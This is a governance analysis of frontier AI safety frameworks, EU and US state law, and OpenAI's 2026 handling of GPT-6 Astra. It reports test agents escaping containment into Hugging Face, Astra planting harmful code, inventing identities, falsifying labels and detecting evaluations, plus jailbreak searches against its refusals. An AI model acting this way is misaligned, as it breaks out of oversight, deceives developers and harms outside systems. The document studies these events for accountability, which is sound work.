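The example depends on how rivals respond when one company stops. OpenAI's two-week training pause in the summer of 2026 was a small test of this. When it announced the pause and the delay to its largest planned run, OpenAI did not make either conditional on what competitors did.

OpenAI has since said that its pause in training and testing set it back competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. But the setback does not seem to have been crippling. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, people were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A leading company can evidently withstand a short pause, but a year's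 delay to develop safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build could be much harder to withstand.

Rivals did not respond by publicly calling for faster development. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Sam Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies. By mid-September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is weak evidence against the fear that rivals will always exploit a pause, because the security incidents that summer gave both companies other reasons for caution. Records of competitors' training compute and safety spending before and after the pause would be much better evidence.

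It would also help to know how much a careful company influences the others by staying in the race. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later built similar classifiers against biological weapons, which supports its claim to have influence. But the policy that rivals imitated included a promise to pause, so they may also imitate the withdrawal of that promise, as GovAI fears. If OpenAI removes the duty to halt at the Critical level from its next framework and cites competitors as the reason, the critics' case will be much stronger. If it keeps that duty and starts publishing something like Risk Reports, Anthropic's decision will look better.

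It is also unclear how much safety research requires the newest models. If researchers could learn nearly as much from year-old models, a company that stopped developing newer ones would lose little of its ability to contribute to that research. Anthropic could provide evidence by identifying which of its past safety results depended on having a frontier model.

Companies would have much less reason to fear stopping if they could verify one another's behaviour. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for such verification. They agree with Anthropic that companies are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic put in charge of its policy in 2024. Another signatory,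 John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing such arrangements before the government became involved.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports combining collective action by companies with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. In the post summarised on 1 December, OpenAI proposed shared limits that no developer could pass without showing it had adequate safeguards. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Progress would be measured partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The proposal does not specify the first limit or what a company would have to show to pass it, so developers do not yet have a common rule for checking one another.

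## What outside testers and the law can require

Outsiders already check some of AI companies' work, though the companies have no common rule for checking one another. Private and government testers try out new models before release, but they cannot delay a release even if they find a danger. Laws in Europe and California now require parts of the evaluation process. Regulators can punish a company, but they depend heavily on what it tells them.

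### Testing before release

A company may give an unreleased model to METR, the UK's AI Security Institute or the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for testing. It may also bring in specialists such as Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills, or Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each made a voluntary agreement to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release.

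Outside testers usually get limited time, technical information and access to the model. They may also get a different version from the one customers will use, because training often continues while they work. The final model may therefore lack dangers they found or have dangers they ruled out. Ideally, they get both a version that rarely refuses requests and the version the company plans to release.

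Testers using an ordinary interface see only a model's answers, not the written reasoning that might show it has detected a test. Access to the model's internal activity could reveal this even when the written reasoning doesn't, but it would also expose more of the company's secrets.

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 describes a fairly generous arrangement. METR had access for four weeks before release, could read the model's reasoning, and received OpenAI's answers to questions about its training. It estimated that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes, and concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the threats it examined. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, so readers cannot tell whether METR would have been free to publish a much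 worse finding.

Outside testers can also find specific flaws. CAISI, which had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, found two security flaws that an attacker could combine to take over the computer systems the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

A finding about a model's character is harder to act on. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. According to the model's system card, Anthropic believed it had largely fixed the underlying problem, and it released a later version. Outside testing served its purpose, since Anthropic learned of the problem in time to work on it, but the company alone decided that the fix was good enough.

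None of the company frameworks gives an outside tester a veto. This is defensible because testers see only part of the evidence, and a company that feared a veto might invite fewer testers or friendlier ones. A company could still promise that a written warning from a tester would suspend a release until its board had replied. Testers' influence currently comes mainly from the right to publish, so a company that controls publication removes most of that influence. Testers also need the company's goodwill to get access to its next model. This applies even to government institutes while access remains voluntary.

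### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

A reviewer who sees the full evidence can find a poorly supported conclusion without running any tests. Anthropic says it wants public reviews of its Risk Reports by outsiders to become a regular practice, but it calls the arrangement an experiment.

Its policy makes a review compulsory only if two conditions hold:

- The report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.
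- The public version leaves out so much that outside readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions.

The first condition holds only if Anthropic itself determines that a model has crossed the threshold, which it has not yet done. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the second holds. Crossing the higher biology threshold would not make a review compulsory, even though the public version of a report on biological weapons is likely to leave out a great deal. The Trust can still request a review of all or part of any report, but it may choose a private one.

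Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability tests and an understanding of how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Those people must also have no close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose success does not depend "entirely" on working with it and similar companies, which still allows a reviewer to earn much of its income from the industry.

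Reviewers may see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the evidence and reasoning, state where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce risk, and judge whether the public redactions are justified. They must not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. This is much better than letting the company approve what they publish.

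Since July 2026, Anthropic has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one sees each part. This lets specialists concentrate on what they know. However, a biologist who reads only the biology section might miss a security weakness, described elsewhere in the report, that undermines that section's conclusion.

The review also comes late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers after the two executives have approved it, within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment. The report itself can take up to seven months, so a public model might be in use for about eight months before the outside commentary appears. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

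Although no model had triggered the compulsory rule, outsiders published at least two relevant reviews in 2026, METR's criticism of the February report's section on automated research and the assessment of the biology finding on Mythos 5.1, both described earlier. They gave readers useful reasons for doubt, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to change a decision when a reviewer disagrees.

### Europe's AI Act and Code of Practice

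The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the main duties of developers are to evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

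These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 provides that detail in its chapter on safety and security. Companies can sign the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signing makes this easier because, as CSET explains, regulators will treat adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

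The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, closely follows the companies' own frameworks but requires more in places. Signatories must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, they must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far. A company therefore cannot leave out one of the four because good tests do not exist yet, which OpenAI's five criteria would allow.

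The company must have its framework in place at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. Before release, the company must also decide whether the model's risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, improvements made after testing, and safeguards that people might get around.

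Under Measure 4.2, signatories will "only proceed" with development, release or use if they find the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, repeat the assessment, and restrict or withdraw the model where necessary. This is Europe's closest equivalent to the binding rule that "Model evaluation for extreme risks" left open in 2023. It is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, which has no such general rule. But each company writes and justifies its own standard for acceptable risk. A company could try to include its competitors' behaviour in that standard, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether to object.

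The company must also give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model is on the market. It has to explain why it considers the risk acceptable, what could make that conclusion wrong, and how it made the decision. It must also supply all the relevant test results and, from each relevant test, at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more examples. Random selection makes it harder to present only the most reassuring answers, but five examples would usually miss uncommon behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 5% of cases, the chance that at least one of five examples shows it is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

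The AI Office may let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if the company sends its main argument for release without delay. The public could then use a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full evidence. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release.

Signatories to the Code must have independent outsiders evaluate the model unless it is comparably safe to one already assessed or the company cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access evaluators should get, which includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. This is deeper access than an ordinary interface gives, but the Code leaves much of what counts as "adequate"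 access open to interpretation.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, again with an exception for comparably safe models. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Extending these protections to pre-release testers would solve much of the problem with METR's GPT-5 arrangement.

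The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

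### California's and New York's laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Both thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

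New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year after California's law and mostly copies it. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 after reaching a deal to change it. She objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) on 27 March 2026.

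| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement a year later | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Computing power used in training | Above 10^25 operations (presumption) | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | None | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year |
| Report on a new model | To the AI Office, in detail (Code) | To the public, in summary | To the public, in summary |
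| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days (Code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

Both state laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, security, internal use and governance. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved, which it can do in a system card.

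An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no specific standards for managing risk. A company could therefore comply with the rule on outside testing by reporting that it used none, provided its framework had not promised any. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier Californian proposals would have required third-party audits. New York also dropped an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

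New York also gave up something more important, a ban on large developers releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 included the ban, but the amended law does not. A court would have had to decide what was "unreasonable", which is difficult, but the ban would have applied even to a company with a very weak framework.

The two states also define a reportable incident narrowly. Catastrophic harm counts, as does theft of a model's weights or loss of control if it results in injury or death. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such deception. A model that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer would probably not qualify, but under the European Code its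 developer might have to report the break-in within five days.

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. In New York, the state must agree to any other schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records laws, so companies can be more open in them, but outside experts cannot check them.

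From January, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers ownership and contacts, not safety. The department can add reporting requirements by regulation, without new legislation.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose a company would lose $50 million in sales by delaying a release for two weeks to finish the tests in its framework. If it skipped them and California proved a single violation, the state could fine it at most $1 million. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to explain itself, which might matter more. In Europe, the largest fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

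### Separate documents for the law

These laws make it risky for a company to put ambitious promises in a legally binding framework, so OpenAI and Anthropic have separated their voluntary policies from their legal ones. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it uses other documents to address legal requirements that differ from the policy. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law.

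In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the European Code. OpenAI said at the time that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond what the law requires.

In some respects, the legal document covers more than the voluntary one. The Preparedness Framework set no thresholds for deception and loss of control, but the legal document has three levels for them. A model reaches the second level if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests, including detection by people or systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI calls these levels exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. The document also covers manipulation, which OpenAI had stopped tracking in 2025, but defines no levels for it. OpenAI argues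 that monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than testing beforehand. The Code calls for measurable levels, but OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail than it published.

Elsewhere the legal document is looser. OpenAI says it "may" consult outside experts. The document covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight. The Code requires a new report on a company's most capable models every six months unless their abilities, tendencies and means of acting are unchanged, or another exception applies. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the report, and need not do so if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. If a model became more deceptive without becoming more capable, the Code could require a new report when OpenAI's wording would not.

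The most important omission from the document OpenAI has designated as its "frontier AI framework" is the Preparedness Framework's duty to halt development at the Critical level. California can fine a company for breaking its designated framework. Because that document omits the duty to halt, the state might have to rely on its separate ban on materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk if OpenAI ignored the duty. OpenAI could argue that it made the promise in good faith, which the law accepts as a defence if the statement was also reasonable.

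A good argument for keeping two documents is that if every research goal were enforceable, lawyers would advise the company to remove the difficult ones. But many readers will assume that the better-known policy is the one with legal force. OpenAI and Anthropic could prevent this by marking which promises in their voluntary policies also appear in the legal document.

### The European Commission's first cases

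The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. As the Future of Life Institute explains, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require a company to reduce a serious risk or restrict a model's availability. It can also fine a company that refuses to cooperate.

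The Commission began using these powers, or at least preparing to, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews reported on the case in mid-October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), the AI Office had asked both companies for more information, and the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). An investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

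*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. The companies' best argument is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The research models that broke into Hugging Face fit this description well, because OpenAI never intended to release them. The exemption also has a sensible purpose, because researchers could do little if every experimental model needed the paperwork of a finished product.

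The Commission can reply that the exemption covers only activity before a model goes on the market, so it would not protect tests of a model that customers could already use. It can also point out that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions". The companies can answer that they meant to run a simulation, and that an accident should not turn it into a real-world test. The Commission could still argue that the models were in fact acting on real systems.

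The Commission could instead investigate the companies' released models. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model" is a reason to update the Model Report on a model already on the market. The AI Office could ask whether the company reconsidered the risk from its public models after a similar model broke out of a test. This seems a stronger basis for a case than applying the Act directly to an unreleased research model, because the exemption leaves these duties in place.

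Timing may be another obstacle, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The Act's duties already applied in July, but the Commission would have an easier case if it focused on what the companies did or failed to do after its powers began.

The Commission also needs enough experts to judge the replies. When the Code came out, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 staff. They expected only about five to 15 companies to face the strictest duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 limit within a few years. If the Commission does not raise that limit or set priorities, its staff could spend much of their time on models that are far from the most dangerous.

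### Which steps are now compulsory

The law now covers most steps of the process for a large developer that operates in both Europe and California, but it leaves many of the most important decisions to the company. In this table, "Code" marks duties that a company accepts by signing the European Code.

| Step | Legal duty | Still up to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Define and publish them (California); make them measurable (Code) | Where to set them |
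| Tests | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave (EU) | Which tests to use and which results count as dangerous |
| Outside testing before release | Disclose how far outsiders were involved (California); use them, with exceptions (Code) | Whom to choose and, outside the Code, whether to use anyone |
| Training and internal use | Describe how the company manages the risk and send summaries to the state (California); proceed only if the risk is acceptable (Code) | What risk is acceptable |
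| Release | Reduce systemic risk (EU); follow the published framework (California) | Whether to go ahead, unless the Commission intervenes |
| Approval | Describe internal governance (California); assign clear responsibilities (Code) | Who makes the final decision |
| Incidents | Report those that meet the legal definition (EU and California) | Whether to disclose others |
| Outside review of a full risk assessment | None | Whether to have one, and whether to publish it |

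Neither Europe nor California requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. The European system comes closer, because the Commission can reject a company's reasoning and have the model withdrawn. This power is useful unless people have already downloaded the model's weights.

California's approach depends on the quality of companies' promises, so a company that promises less is less exposed to penalties. The state can punish a company for breaking its framework, but the company can weaken the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state cannot reject that justification. A minimum standard for thresholds and outside testing would close this gap.

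## GPT-6 Astra from first warning to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, where the company has promised to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. That promise appears only in OpenAI's voluntary policy, so the case shows how the company acts on a costly commitment that no regulator enforces.

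### The first warning, 7 August

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, which was still in development. It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High in cybersecurity.

The next day, OpenAI announced the finding and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. These included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the weights, and monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

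OpenAI had voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on a model because of the model's hacking abilities.

OpenAI changed the controls on Astra after an early warning, before it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Without that warning, Astra might have spent another 25 days under the old controls. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*).

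Constantin asked whether the caution had come too late, because OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in three weeks. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, but a more capable model would make any further containment failure more dangerous.

### Which pauses followed from Astra

In a single post on 18 August, OpenAI described its response to both the Hugging Face intrusion in July and Astra's test results in August. Readers could easily credit the framework with pauses that had another cause, because the post covers both events.

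| What OpenAI did | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Stopped frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in research clusters, then restored work case by case | Hugging Face |
| Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face |
| Required monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly Hugging Face |
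| Paused Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls | Astra's results |
| Extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools | Astra's results |
| Held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August | Both |

OpenAI's explanation of the two-week pause changed slightly. On 18 August, OpenAI named both events as reasons for temporarily slowing down. On 1 September, it wrote that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its infrastructure, monitoring and alignment training. Fortune reported that OpenAI had also told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

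These statements are compatible if OpenAI already wanted tighter controls and the intrusion made them urgent. But in that case, the two-week pause is poor evidence that OpenAI obeyed its rule on Critical models. The narrower pause on 7 August did clearly follow from the framework. It affected only Astra work that fell short of the new controls.

On 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, OpenAI restarted the largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments. OpenAI said that new safety and security requirements were in place, but did not say which results had convinced it that the run was safe.

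Much of the company's other work, including work on products for customers, had continued throughout. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or pausing some work, but that "neither is stopping."

The new monitoring added a lasting computing overhead of about 20%, though this varied widely between tasks. If the monitored work would fill 1,000 chips on its own, OpenAI would need about 200 more for the monitoring. With no spare chips, it could do only as much work as 833 chips would do without monitoring (1,000 ÷ 1.2), a loss of about 17%. Monitoring would take up a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power, because the estimate covers only monitored work.

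### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September and published the details two days later in Astra's system card. The rating relied on automated tests and long exercises supervised by experts.

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable code, a short description and the fix, but no working attack, and it has five attempts. The grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model receives full marks for a flaw if any attempt reaches the last of these. Astra achieved a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested.

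OpenAI suspected that memory had helped Astra. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. The newer set of 20 flaws reduces this problem because all of them became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this set, Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. The two previously unknown flaws it used could hardly have come from memory.

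Both tests start from a known flaw, whereas the Critical definition concerns finding new flaws without human help. The expert exercises came closer to that definition. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

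Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack. It broke into the public release after another 12 hours. In less than 12 hours, Astra also found new flaws in the operating system and used one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could break through the kind of software that forms the first barrier containing a model. It set 22 challenges using software modelled on its own internal systems. Astra broke through in ten, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. OpenAI noted that it also relies on further barriers around this one. Even so, the result is a strong reason to secure the development environment before testing such a model.

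Irregular, the outside firm that tests models' hacking skills, found a similar jump in ability. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Its successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

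A strict reader could therefore have argued for a High rating. The Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described successful expert exercises on two. Irregular may also have defined "hardened" more strictly. OpenAI was still right to choose Critical, because a model that can break a current browser without guidance is dangerous even if it still fails against some targets.

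The rating applied only to cybersecurity. OpenAI treated Astra as High for biological and chemical weapons and found it below High for AI self-improvement.

### Whether Astra would stay within its limits

OpenAI said it had to guard against both misuse and unauthorised attacks by Astra itself, during development as well as after release.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack a system without permission. It took some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking when they broke into Hugging Face, and hid a second copy of each answer in a nearby system that the model was not supposed to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in about 55% of runs, while Astra did not attack it in any.

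OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model and had a monitor look for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times.

The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions outside the task. In some, it tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project or invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it took such actions in only 2 of 500 runs.

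The contrast suggests that clear instructions are an easy and effective safeguard, but that Astra did not reliably infer the limits without them. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may be less likely to attack real systems. The institute was cautious about this explanation, because models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting.

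Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. However, in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

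Together, these tests support OpenAI's claim that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, but not the stronger conclusion that it would stay within its limits in unfamiliar work. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests did not establish reliability in other settings.

### Safeguards and release, 3 September

OpenAI considered three main disasters that misuse could cause: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. Its first defence was to train Astra to refuse requests that could contribute to such attacks.

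OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with a fixed set of prompts that AI models had written to get past them. Half came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4–94.4%), compared with 59% (53.9–64.1%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so the improvement would probably be smaller against entirely new attacks.

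A refusal rate of 91.5% would also be too low by itself. If an attacker tried 20 such prompts and the results were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.915^20, or about 83%. OpenAI therefore added classifiers that can pause an answer while another system checks it, and stricter refusals for accounts that look risky. The 91.5% rate is for Astra without these safeguards.

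OpenAI searched for ways past the whole system. One part of its automated search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Much of OpenAI's own search had the advantage of access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules. The firms' result is encouraging, but people with more information or time might still find a severe jailbreak.

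OpenAI monitors Astra when customers use it with tools, and can stop a task if the model appears to be acting without permission. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The public version does not offer Astra's full hacking ability. OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On one set of tasks that involved writing a trial exploit to prove a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4% with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% and 90% respectively.

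The public therefore got slightly less help from Astra on plain requests of this kind than from the weaker model before it. The safety of the release depended on preventing people from bypassing the refusals and on vetting the defenders well. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

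The final decision followed the procedure in OpenAI's framework. Staff described the safeguards in a confidential report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The system card summarizes the report and the leaders' conclusion but does not describe the group's discussion, so readers cannot tell whether any member objected.

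### Had OpenAI set a Critical standard first?

OpenAI's 2025 framework required a halt until the company had specified a Critical standard. The framework also states that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but the company had not published an update when it rated Astra Critical.

OpenAI's defence is that it acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical. It imposed stricter controls once it suspected this, stopped the work that did not meet them, and delayed the release while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September, it said that those safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to develop new exploits for hardened critical systems or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without permission.

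This resembles a standard, but OpenAI published it after much of the work was done. On 18 August, the company wrote that it had spent the previous weeks defining stronger security requirements and starting to implement them. Some Astra training and testing already met the requirements and was continuing, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. The framework calls for halting development, which is broader than pausing only the parts that fall short.

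OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt began only on 1 September, when it formally rated Astra Critical. The wording allows this reading, since the halt applies to models that have reached the threshold. For models that OpenAI expects to reach it, the framework requires additional safeguards, which OpenAI did introduce. But on this reading there was little left to halt, because Astra was two days from release. A company could also usually avoid the duty by not rating a model until it was nearly finished.

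The published requirements also don't specify how often a safeguard could fail before Astra would be unfit for further training, though they list OpenAI's controls in some detail. OpenAI may have had such limits internally. Critics had pointed out in 2025 that the framework contained no Critical standard, so OpenAI had more than a year to write one.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, a month after it had restarted its largest run. The paper says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

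On the public evidence, OpenAI served the purpose of its rule fairly well but did not follow its wording. It slowed down at considerable cost and improved its safeguards before release. However, it did not show that it had specified a Critical standard before continuing development, and it never halted all development of Astra. Fortune had understood the framework as a commitment to pause development at the threshold to work out further protections, and many other readers probably did too.

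A complete halt, however, would have blocked some of the work that made Astra safer, because training the model to refuse attacks and respect restrictions is also development. A better rule would allow only work that tests or improves safeguards until the company has published its standard. This would have permitted much of what OpenAI did in August while making the restart of the large run depend on a standard that outsiders could read.

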